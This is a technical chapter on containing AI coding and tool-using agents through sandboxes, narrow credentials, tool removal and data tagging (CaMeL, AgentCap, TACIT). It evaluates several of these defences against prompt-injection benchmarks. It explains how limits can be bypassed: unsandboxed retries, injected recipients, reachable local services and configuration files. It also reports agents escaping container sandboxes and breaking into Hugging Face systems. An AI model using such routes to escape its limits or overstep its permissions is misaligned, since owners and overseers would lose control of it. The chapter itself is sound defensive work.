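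The products allow reading by default because developers' tools read files from all over the machine. OpenAI's final design for Windows runs commands under a separate account, which by default can't read the programmer's personal folders. Wiesen explains that OpenAI added a step that gives this account permission to read them, because the company expects the Codex sandbox to read whatever the user can.

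### A test that writes outside the project

Suppose that the agent in the test-repair example decides to fix the fault in the shared library, which is outside the project folder. It puts code in a test file that overwrites one of the library's files, then runs `npm test`. With Claude Code's sandbox on, these are the steps on Linux:

1. The harness uses bubblewrap to create the namespaces and start the shell.
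2. The shell starts `npm`, which starts the test runner. Both inherit the limits.
3. The test file asks the kernel to open the library file for writing.
4. The kernel finds the file in a part of the disk that the namespace presents as read-only. It refuses with the error "Read-only file system".
5. The test fails, and the harness returns the error to the model.

On macOS, the kernel blocks writes to paths that the Seatbelt profile doesn't allow and returns the error "Operation not permitted". On Windows, a disallowed write fails the second of the two checks in the Codex sandbox.

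The kernel checks which file a process is trying to open and what kind of access it is requesting, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. The agent could write the file with a text editor, a Python script or a program it has just compiled, and each would make the same kind of request to the kernel.

After the refusal, Claude Code can retry the failed command outside the sandbox, to allow for tools that don't work inside it. In the ordinary mode the user gets a prompt first, but Anthropic notes that an allow rule for the command also approves the retry. The programmer in the example has allowed `npm test`, so the agent could rerun the test with the programmer's full rights, without a prompt, and overwrite the library. Protection then depends on the text of the command again. The programmer can prevent this by turning off unsandboxed retries.

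### A child process that contacts an unapproved server

Suppose a test starts a small program that reads the production password and tries to send it to an attacker's server. The default settings allow the read, so the network limit has to stop the leak.

Claude Code runs a proxy outside the sandbox. A proxy is a program that makes network connections for other programs. The harness sets variables that direct sandboxed programs to it. If the small program uses a common tool such as `curl`, the tool reads these variables and sends its connection request to the proxy. The proxy looks for the server's name in the list of approved servers and doesn't find it. Depending on the settings, either Claude Code asks the user for approval or the proxy refuses the connection.

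The program could also ignore the variables and try to connect directly. On Linux, its network namespace has no route to the outside, so the kernel returns "Network is unreachable". On macOS, Seatbelt blocks almost every connection except the one to the proxy. The kernel thus prevents programs from bypassing the proxy, which filters connections by server. Hiding the address in the code or computing it at runtime doesn't get around these limits, because the program still has to name a destination to connect.

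In its first attempt on Windows, OpenAI tried to block network access by setting environment variables that sent traffic to a dead end and putting fake versions of some network programs where the shell would find them first. Wiesen calls these limits "advisory" because any program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Even harmless programs with their own network code would have bypassed them. The current version runs offline commands under a separate Windows account, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing connections from that account.

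In the default Codex sandbox, commands can't reach any server. OpenAI warns that if the user turns on network access without the network proxy, commands can contact any server. In Claude Code's mode that bypasses permission prompts, a sandboxed command can also reach servers outside the approved list unless the user has locked the list. Approving a server grants access to everything the server can do, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*.

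The network limit also protects the production database in the example. Most database drivers, the software that programs use to connect to databases, ignore the proxy variables, so in Claude Code's sandbox they can't connect even to an approved server. If the agent mistakes the production settings for the test settings, its cleanup step fails before reaching the database.

The same limit can block harmless work. On Linux, a sandboxed test can't connect directly to a test database that is already running on the programmer's machine. Anthropic suggests running the command that needs the database outside the sandbox, where it has the programmer's full rights. For `npm test`, this would remove the file and network limits from the command that runs the agent's code. Starting the test database inside the sandbox would keep the limits, because a sandboxed command can reach servers it started itself.

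### Why each limit needs the other

If only file changes were limited, the test script could read the password and send it anywhere. If only network access were limited, a sandboxed command could add a line to the file that the programmer's shell runs at startup. The next time the programmer opened a terminal, that line would run outside the sandbox with full network access and could send the password. Anthropic lists other files that a command could use in the same way, including programs that the shell finds by name and Claude Code's own settings.

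Some files like these are inside the project folder, where the agent needs to write, but both sandboxes still protect a few of them. Claude Code blocks changes to Git's hooks and settings, code editors' settings folders, and its own settings files. Codex makes its own configuration folders and Git's entire data folder read-only. Protecting all of Git's folder is simpler to get right, but the agent then can't commit from inside the sandbox.

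These protected paths are another list of forbidden objects, and the list can't include everything that someone might run later, because the agent has to be able to change tests and build scripts. OpenAI advises treating changes to such files as sensitive, since other tools or people may run them outside the sandbox.

With the default settings, the password can leak as soon as someone approves the wrong server. If the sandbox also blocks access to the password file, a sandboxed command cannot read the password, so it cannot send it even after that mistake.

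## Limits on tools, credentials and data

Once an owner approves a mail server, a network sandbox can't distinguish reading a message from sending one. Agents that answer customers, book travel or manage accounts do nearly all their work through services like this. To limit what they can do, an owner can withhold a tool, give the agent a credential with narrow rights, or control which data may go to which recipient.

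### Removing a tool

When an agent uses MCP, the harness gets a list of tools from a server and adds their descriptions to the model's prompt. A large company may have hundreds of tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares two ways of restricting an agent to the tools its role permits. In one, the model's instructions name the permitted tools and forbid the rest. In the other, a proxy between the agent and the tools returns only the permitted ones.

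The collection had 507 tool descriptions based on real services for payments, messaging, software development and other work. Uppala wrote 200 tasks by hand. In each, the tool that best fitted the request belonged to a category the agent had no permission to use. Some tasks named the forbidden operation and others only implied it. In one, a person claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

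The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Written list of permitted tools | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, as they did for Iyer and Babu's hidden tools. The written list is the more informative test. The list worked much better for Llama than for Qwen. An owner couldn't have predicted this, because the two models are about the same size and Llama had made more forbidden choices without guidance.

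Models would probably make these calls less often in ordinary use, because the test's settings forced them to call a tool every time. In a second test, where the models weren't required to call a tool, Uppala gave them the written list and 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Haiku's result may partly reflect a general tendency to avoid tools, since it completed less than 20% of the permitted tasks in the same test. All three models are much less capable than the best current models, which might follow a written list more closely.

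Removing tools had no consistent effect on permitted work. Compared with the written list, completion rose from 77.9% to 82.1% for Llama, fell from 60.7% to 48.6% for Qwen and hardly changed for Haiku. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls that the models attempted, so the differences must come from how the models behaved with a shorter list of tools.

### Why the service has to check too

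Uppala's proxy checks the agent's role again when a call arrives. This second check is necessary because the tool list controls only what the model sees. The model can call a tool it was never shown if the tool's endpoint (the address that receives its calls) still accepts requests from the agent. It might guess the tool's name from similar tools or get it from injected text. An agent with a shell can also send the request with `curl` if it can find the address and a working credential.

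Removing a database tool protects the database only if the agent has no other access to it. Suppose the programmer in the test-repair example removes an MCP tool for the production database but leaves the database password in a file. The agent could still use that password with any database client. To prevent this, the programmer could keep the password on the tool's server, where the agent can't read it, and have that server refuse the agent's calls.

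*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tests a product called Skilder that makes this second check. An agent starts with a list of roles and must "learn" a role before it can use the tools in that role. The server refuses calls to all other tools. It can also enforce limits within a tool, such as a maximum refund of $500.

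In one test, a user asked an ordinary support question, then pressed the agent to delete some accounts. The agents responded safely in 58% of 60 trials when every tool was available, and in all 60 trials with Skilder. The company that sells Skilder designed the tests and ran them on a simulation of its authorisation layer, so the results are better evidence for the design than for the product.

In that test, the agent could not delete the accounts because its session did not let it learn the administrator role. A different set-up with several specialist agents did just as well when it left out the administrator agent. The agent decides which roles to learn, so if the session had permitted the administrator role, a persuaded agent could have learned it and deleted the accounts. An owner applying the safety condition should therefore count every role the agent could learn as a right it already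 holds.

### Credentials for one job

A role usually gives broad rights. If an agent's role includes the refund tool, the agent may be able to refund any customer. Passwords also give broad rights, since anyone who has the production database password can do everything that the account can do.

A narrow credential permits one operation on one object and soon expires. For example, a code-hosting service could issue a token that lets its holder comment on issue 745 for the next ten minutes. Someone who steals the token can comment only on that issue, and only until the token expires.

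Agents often pass work to other agents, so it helps if the holder of a credential can narrow it without going back to the service. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, allow this. A macaroon is a token with a list of restrictions and a signature. The signature uses a keyed hash function *H*, which combines a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code.

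The service has a secret key *k* and issues a token with the identifier *id* and the signature

*s*₀ = *H*(*k*, *id*).

To add a restriction *c*₁, the holder attaches it to the token and replaces the signature with

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁).

A second restriction changes the signature to *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, *c*₂), and so on. When someone presents the token, the service starts from *k*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the token's signature. It also checks that the request meets every restriction. A program that holds *s*₂ can add a third restriction, but it can't remove the second, because that would require *s*₁.

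The harness could take a token for a whole code repository, add the restrictions "read only" and "expires at 15:00", and give the new token to the agent. It would have to keep the original where the agent can't read it, since the restrictions apply only to the new token.

### From a request to a checked call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a new credential for each action an agent proposes. The model's tool calls all go through a wrapper, which asks a separate policy engine for permission. A gateway in front of the tools then checks the credential. In their banking example, a payment works like this:

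1. The model proposes a call to the payment tool. It gives the recipient and chooses a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill.
2. The policy engine checks that the system has not suspended the agent, that the tool is in its catalogue and that the policy permits the stated purpose. The agent's trust score must be high enough, and the recipient must come from an acceptable source. The agent must also have obtained the right to check the balance in the same session, and must not hold another right that the policy forbids it to combine with this one.
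3. If the request passes every check, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose. The token is good for one call within 30 seconds.
4. The gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token is still valid, belongs to this agent and matches the requested action and resource. It then forwards the call.

The check on the recipient is the main protection against prompt injection here. The policy's author marks the user's request and some of the application's own data as trusted, and free text from documents and messages as untrusted. The engine refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted text, but accepts one that the user also named. The stated purpose gives much less protection, because the model supplies it and injected text could contain instructions about which purpose to choose.

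The token fields that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list don't include the recipient, so the wrapper has to send the gateway the same recipient that the engine checked. This isn't a flaw under the design's own assumptions, which treat the wrapper as trusted, but an owner would need to verify that the wrapper does this.

In AgentCap, an agent can pass a token to a helper agent with fewer allowed calls or a shorter lifetime, but it can't increase either. Each time a token is passed on, the number of times it can be passed on again decreases. The action and resource have to stay the same, so a parent agent can't narrow a token that covers all transfers to one that covers only transfers to one supplier. This makes AgentCap's tokens less flexible than macaroons.

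The trust score may cause trouble for honest agents. It starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, while each normal action raises it by 1% of the remaining distance to 1. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so on the default settings one refusal would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56 and stop further payments. The agent would need 79 normal actions to return to 0.8. An attacker could therefore block legitimate payments by getting the agent to propose one forbidden call.

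Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of tasks with planted malicious instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases set in a simulated bank, travel service, workplace and Slack chat system, and InjecAgent has 1,054. Each pair of figures gives the result without AgentCap and then with it.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
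| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

The policies had gaps despite the zeros for GPT-5.4. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy didn't protect an argument or because nobody had labelled a field as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies before the tests and didn't change them afterwards, so the same gaps were probably present for GPT-5.4 but not exploited. A policy that satisfied the safety condition would have stopped those attacks with either model. The other successful attacks only aimed to make the model write a particular reply, which a guard on tool calls can't prevent.

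These results come from single runs, and the people who wrote the policies had read the descriptions of the users' tasks, whereas the owner of a general assistant doesn't know in advance what people will ask for. In the same tests, a system called Progent had the model write a policy for each task. With GPT-4o, it completed only 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, often because the policy didn't allow for a legitimate value.

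PACE (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks each call just before it runs. It uses the user's authenticated request to determine what the agent may do, and looks for ways untrusted data could have influenced the call. It had the lowest or joint-lowest attack rate in 76 of 79 comparisons. However, the tested version can restore calls that one of its checks has blocked, so the formal guarantee for the stricter version doesn't fully cover it.

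### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a weakness in this design and presents CaMeL, a system that addresses it.

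Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example from the paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, it might look like this:

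```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has added two lines to the notes. One tells the agent to delete the user's files, which has no effect because the program contains no deletion step and the quarantined model can't add one. The other gives the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model may return that address, and the last step would then send the document to the attacker. The weakness in Willison's original design is that an attacker can change the data that passes through the program's steps, though not the steps themselves.

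CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system based on CaMeL, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. When the program calculates one value from another, the interpreter carries the tags over, so `address` has the notes as its source. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that examines the values and their tags.

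A suitable policy would let the program send a document only to people who may read it. If only the user and Bob may read it, and the system knows Bob's real address, the attacker's address fails the check. If the attacker changes the document's name instead, Bob would receive only a document he was already allowed to read.

If CaMeL doesn't know Bob's address, it can't tell the real one from a false one, because both come from the notes. It can then ask the user, so it depends on human approval in some of the cases where an attack is most plausible. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people have to write and maintain the policies, and that too many questions will tire users.

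### How well CaMeL works

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) quotes CaMeL's own results for two models on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in each of the four settings, and one of 963 attacks succeeded. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 1.4% of tasks in the travel setting and about half in the other three. The completion percentages appear to be for tasks under attack, because they correspond to whole numbers of attacked trials.

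Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. Without attacks and with the policy checks off, it completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with each. The drop is large, though the figures are imprecise because there are only 16 different tasks.

Even with the policy checks off, only five of 622 completed attack trials succeeded, so the checks had few attacks left to stop. Garby and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the attacks need a tool that would never appear in the program for the user's task, so separating the two models is generally enough to stop them. With the checks on, no attack succeeded in the completed runs, though many runs didn't finish.

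An agent can have a low attack rate because it fails to finish its tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that, in its tests, much of CaMeL's low attack rate came from tasks CaMeL left unfinished. The privileged model often wrote a valid program that retrieved the right information but never gave an answer or took the final action. Attack rates for these systems therefore mean little without completion rates.

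The interpreter can also track data incorrectly. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal information about a secret by skipping a step, and that CaMeL's tags don't always record this. They also found cases in which untrusted values became trusted after ordinary operations on text. There is no proof that CaMeL's tracking is complete. Some of these faults would be hard to exploit, because the program usually comes from a model that has read only the user's request.

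Garby and colleagues built their own agent on a small programming language and used a proof-checking program to verify that its tracking has no such leaks, within stated limits. With enforcement on, the agent completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model. But the agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner may declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

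CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents that each used CaMeL. The coordinating agent asked one agent for information from a database and included a summary of it in a message to the agent that handled notifications. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the attacker's text and added an unwanted email to its program.

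To fix this, Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the new arrangement. The improvement from 0.2% to zero matters more than its size suggests, because their example shows that using CaMeL in each agent leaves a gap that an attacker who knew about it could target.

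*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Some attacks still succeed by changing what the agent sees, which can mislead it without adding a step to its plan.

### Are CaMeL's capabilities really capabilities?

In CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", the tags on data are called "capabilities". Karp (2025), in *Capabilities and prompt injection*, shared a news item about the system on cap-talk, a mailing list about capability security. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, replied that the tags "don't even sound vaguely like ocaps" (object capabilities).

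Miller thought the tags sounded more like taint tracking, a method that marks untrusted data and follows it through a program. He expected the method to be useful if the model writing the program only makes innocent mistakes. But he doubted that it could provide the hard guarantees claimed in the paper, because a fallible programmer could accidentally write anything that a malicious one might. Stopping all such programs would require much fuller tracking of information, which would also reject a lot of correct code.

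Miller was responding to a sentence from Willison's summary, and he called his reaction cursory. Later work supports him on both points. Garby and colleagues found that the tracking had leaks and that far fewer tasks were completed when the policy checks were on. Miller is also right about the word "capability". A CaMeL tag describes a piece of data. A policy can use the tag to decide whether a call may proceed, but the tag gives no rights to anyone, unlike a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense.

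The two mechanisms prevent different kinds of harm. Suppose a user asks for test data to be cleaned up, and the privileged model by mistake writes a program that empties the production tables. No untrusted data is involved, so the tags show nothing wrong, and only a specific policy against the deletion would stop it. If the agent has no credential for the production database, the deletion fails even without that policy.

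In the email example, the agent needs the rights to read documents and send messages, so removing either would make the task impossible. The tags let the agent keep both rights but stop it from sending this document to that address. An owner can combine the two methods by removing the rights a task doesn't need and tracking data that passes between the rest.

### Capabilities in a programming language

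Odersky and colleagues use object capabilities to control data as well as actions. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes its actions as Scala 3 programs, which the compiler checks before they run. Like many compilers, it checks each value's type, such as number or text. An experimental Scala 3 feature called capture checking also records which capabilities a value can use.

If a function writes to a file, its type includes the capability for that file. A function whose type includes no capabilities is "pure". It can calculate a result from its input, but it can't write to a file, use the network or print anything.

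TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can apply a pure function to the contents, and the result is also wrapped. If the agent applies a function that could send the contents somewhere, the compiler rejects the program. The compiler also prevents the agent from keeping a capability after the part of the program that needed it has ended. A "safe mode" bans language features that would let a program hide the capabilities it uses.

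The wrapper addresses a leak that a command sandbox doesn't stop. When the agent prints a file, the harness adds the contents to the prompt, which goes to the hosting company if the model runs in the cloud. In the test-repair example, the password would have left the machine this way without any command using the network. TACIT shows the real contents of a wrapped value on the user's screen but sends the cloud model only `Classified(****)`. If the task requires a model to read the secret, the agent can pass the wrapped value to a trusted local model, whose answer also comes back wrapped.

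Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project that contained passwords and other secrets. Each model had 120 trials with injected instructions and 11 in which a malicious user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. MiniMax gave away secrets in eight of the 11 trials with a malicious user. With the wrapper, Sonnet still completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks and MiniMax 90.0%.

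Models did about as well on most tasks when they wrote Scala instead of making ordinary tool calls. On simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. On SWE-bench Lite, a test of repairing real software, MiniMax solved 41.7% of the problems with TACIT and 43.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that repairs depend more on shell commands, which fit less naturally into their system.

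They also describe TACIT's completion rates on AgentDojo as comparable to CaMeL's, which is generous to TACIT. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks in all four settings, trailing by 21 percentage points in the Slack setting and 28.5 in the workplace setting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were closer except in the travel setting, where TACIT completed 64% of tasks and CaMeL almost none. One of 1,926 attacks on TACIT counted as successful, because the agent had quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation.

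*LACUNA* (2026) uses the same Scala feature in a system where the model fills in missing parts of a program. The model can call a tool only if the surrounding program makes the necessary capability available at that point, so a programmer can give different parts of one task different rights.

TACIT's guarantee depends on the compiler, its own library and the local model. It applies only to files in folders that the owner has marked as secret, so if the owner forgets a copy of a password in another folder, the agent can read it as ordinary text. The types don't stop an agent from revealing information through how long a calculation takes.

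For a coding agent, the most important limit is that the compiler doesn't check what the commands it runs do. TACIT can restrict which commands the agent starts, but permitting `npm test` leaves the same gap as it does in a command allowlist. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend running TACIT with a sandbox.

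## What can still go wrong when a capability is removed

Suppose the programmer in the test-repair example has set strict limits. The agent can write only in the project folder, can't read the password or connect to the production database, and can contact only one server, which supplies software packages. These limits prevent the three forbidden effects only if they work as intended and the programmer has accounted for everything the agent can do through other programs. Even then, the agent can do damage with the rights it still has.

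### Misusing a right the task needs

An agent that can edit code can write bad code. To make a failing test pass, it might delete the line that checks the result, or fix the fault but introduce a security flaw elsewhere. An agent that can send email can quote a customer the wrong price. Removing an agent's other capabilities doesn't prevent these mistakes, because the harmful action uses the same capability as the useful one. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends limits on files and network access but leaves the risk of inaccurate output to the user.

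A sandbox doesn't improve the code an agent writes. In a survey by LocalStack, 54% of respondents said they encounter more bugs in AI-generated code (Help Net Security, *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development*, 2026). LocalStack sells environments for testing cloud software, so it has an interest in the result. Some of the extra bugs may also come from extra code, since 65% of respondents said their teams now produce at least twice as much as before.

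Attackers can also misuse the rights an agent keeps. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, which gives an agent only the tools for its type of task and checks each call. On AgentDojo, it reduced the share of successful attacks only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that the attacks arrive in the text that tools return, whereas AgentWarden controls the calls. But most of these attacks need a tool call to do harm, so the agent must usually have carried them out with tools that AgentWarden allowed.

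Some of those tools were probably unnecessary. AgentWarden sorts tasks into only six broad types, and its attack rate on the banking tasks didn't change. Garby and colleagues estimate that most of the banking attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a narrower set of tools should stop many of them. But it can't stop an attack that uses the payment tool when the user has asked for a payment.

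An owner can sometimes divide a broad right into a routine part and a dangerous part. In a column for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar, gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices. The agent may read the financial records and propose corrections, but it needs separate authorisation to issue a payment or change a supplier's bank details. Someone has to build tools and credentials that keep the two parts separate, and a person has to decide whether to authorise the dangerous actions. That person may approve requests as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did.

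Code is harder to divide this way, because a good edit and a bad one can change the same line. The main remedy is to review and test the code before anyone relies on it. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-review software. Of the developers surveyed, 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they review it before committing it. One reason may be that 38% found it more work to review than their colleagues' code. Tests can also miss problems. Of LocalStack's respondents, 97% reported failures in live systems that their test environments can't reliably catch.

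An uncaught mistake matters less if the programmer can undo it. Keeping a copy of the project outside the agent's reach takes some storage, but it lets the programmer recover deleted files. A backup can't undo actions such as sending an email.

### Services that extend the agent's reach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their sandbox through a service it was allowed to contact, then broke into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Tech Wire Asia (2026) concludes that package registries, software mirrors and other approved services are part of the boundary around an agent.

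According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), people who write a list of approved servers (an allowlist) usually consider what data could leave through each one. They should also consider what each server can do, because an allowlist "hands your AI workload the reach of any destination it can take over". The same problem affects any system that runs untrusted code behind an allowlist, including the machines that automatically build and test software.

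In the test-repair example, the agent has permission to contact one server, but its authority includes whatever it can make that server do. To count this in the worst case, the owner can start with the agent's own processes and add other programs step by step:

*P*₀ = the agent's processes

*P*ₙ₊₁ = *P*ₙ and every program that a member of *P*ₙ can contact

The owner stops when a step adds nothing new. The agent's authority is at most what the programs in the final set can do with their combined rights. In this example, the first step adds the package server. If that server can contact any address on the internet, the second step adds the whole internet, even though the agent's own list of approved servers has only one entry.

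For most networked machines, this count will include far too much to be useful, because it assumes the agent can take over every program it contacts. An owner can reasonably stop counting at a program that does one narrow job whatever requests it receives, like the small program that only reports the number of customers. A large service with many functions and users is a poor place to stop, because even if its makers tested it well against ordinary clients, an agent can spend hours trying unusual requests.

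An agent's capabilities can include what it can do through other programs on the programmer's machine. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports research by Pillar in which agents in Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI could reach a local service with rights outside their sandboxes. Developers' machines often run services that manage containers, build software or host databases, and any of these could do things for the agent that it can't do itself.

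GitLab recommends restricting the service as well as the agent. A package server should be able to contact only the registries it supplies packages from, and it should refuse functions that ordinary clients never use. GitLab also advises owners to watch for unusual traffic and to protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as carefully as one open to the internet. With these restrictions, an agent that took over the package server would gain much less.

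Each restriction creates another list for someone to maintain, and an installation will fail when a project needs a package from a new source. The programmer could instead install the packages in advance and cut the connection, but then the agent would have to stop and ask whenever it needed a library nobody had foreseen. This might never happen during a small repair, though it could make the agent nearly useless for starting a new project. OpenAI apparently considers some of this inconvenience worthwhile, since its response to the incident included more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access.

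### Trusted programs that act on the agent's files

The agent can also influence a program it never contacts by changing a file the program reads. A code editor may scan the project for settings, look for a Python interpreter or check the state of the Git repository without the programmer asking. If the editor runs outside the sandbox, it does this with the programmer's rights. The programs the agent can reach therefore include every program that acts on a file the agent can write.

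Cohen and colleagues describe seven weaknesses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, another Google coding tool. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that the sandbox allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it or treated it as safe, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that most of the fixes were in place, but Google didn't patch its two weaknesses, which it rated as hard to exploit. They depend on a developer trusting a repository that contains malicious instructions. That may be unlikely for someone who works only on their own code, but programmers who review strangers' contributions do something similar every day. Pillar has a reason to emphasise the danger, because it sells a product that monitors how programs use files written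 by agents, but the other companies' patches are good evidence that the weaknesses were real.

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block agents from writing to configuration files, wherever they are. Any list of such files will be incomplete. The rule also blocks legitimate work, because fixing a test sometimes requires changing the test runner's settings. Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can start programs outside the sandbox. This allows legitimate changes but adds approval prompts.

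NVIDIA also recommends running the whole editor, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. The owner then doesn't need a complete list of dangerous files, because the programs that read them have the same limits as the agent. But the programmer may have to reinstall extensions and tools inside the sandbox, and any login details the editor needs have to go in too. The agent might then be able to use those details, unless the owner keeps them in a separate service that makes the authenticated requests.

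Even this arrangement protects the programmer only until someone runs the repaired program outside the sandbox. The sandbox can delay this until after a review, but the reviewer still has to find the problem.

### Flaws in the boundary

A limit on an agent's rights is only as reliable as the software that enforces it and the person who configured it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether AI models can escape from containers. Containers isolate programs from the rest of a machine but share its kernel. The benchmark's 18 scenarios cover the kernel, the software that runs containers and the software that manages groups of them. Each scenario contains a known type of weakness, such as a configuration mistake or an unpatched flaw.

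When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the leading models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes and sometimes through harder weaknesses. None solved the hardest scenarios, according to the UK AI Security Institute's announcement, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* In an update to the paper, Marchand and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, escaped at least once in every scenario. The newer models could use up to 40 times as much text per attempt as the earlier ones, so improvements in the models themselves explain only part of the difference.

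The researchers put the weaknesses there, told the models to escape and had nobody watching for attempts, so the results don't show how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained sandbox in ordinary use. But an owner shouldn't assume that a leading model will miss a known weakness. Models also found four ways out that the benchmark's designers hadn't intended. If specialists leave such gaps, a programmer who copies a configuration from the internet probably will too.

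Careful configuration removes many of these weaknesses, and installing updates promptly removes others. Marchand and colleagues also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as a minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary rights. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that defeats this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the physical one. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test escapes from hypervisors, so it provides no evidence of how well they contain an agent.

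Stronger isolation takes more work to run. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that containers and small virtual machines require someone to prepare and maintain system images, and that their start-up time becomes noticeable when an agent runs many short commands. gVisor, an alternative, puts an extra kernel between a program and the host's kernel, but it slows build tools and doesn't support all of them. *Sandlock* proposes a lighter sandbox, so it may stress these drawbacks. An owner can avoid most of the start-up delay by keeping one virtual machine running for the whole session, but files and secrets may then accumulate in it.

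### How much work restrictions cost

Restrictions can make a task impossible or lead an agent to fail a task it could have completed. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under a strict policy based on material from NIST, the US standards agency. The policy made seven of the 89 tasks (about 8%) impossible by design and allowed at least one solution to each of the other 82.

On tasks with a permitted solution, agents succeeded in 66.2% of trials in which the policy blocked nothing and in 46.7% of trials in which it blocked at least one action. Blocking may not explain the whole gap, because harder tasks may lead agents both to try more forbidden actions and to fail more often for other reasons. The comparison also doesn't capture cases in which an agent expected a refusal and gave up on a good approach without trying it. The policy hardly affected most tasks, so the harm was concentrated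 in a few kinds of work.

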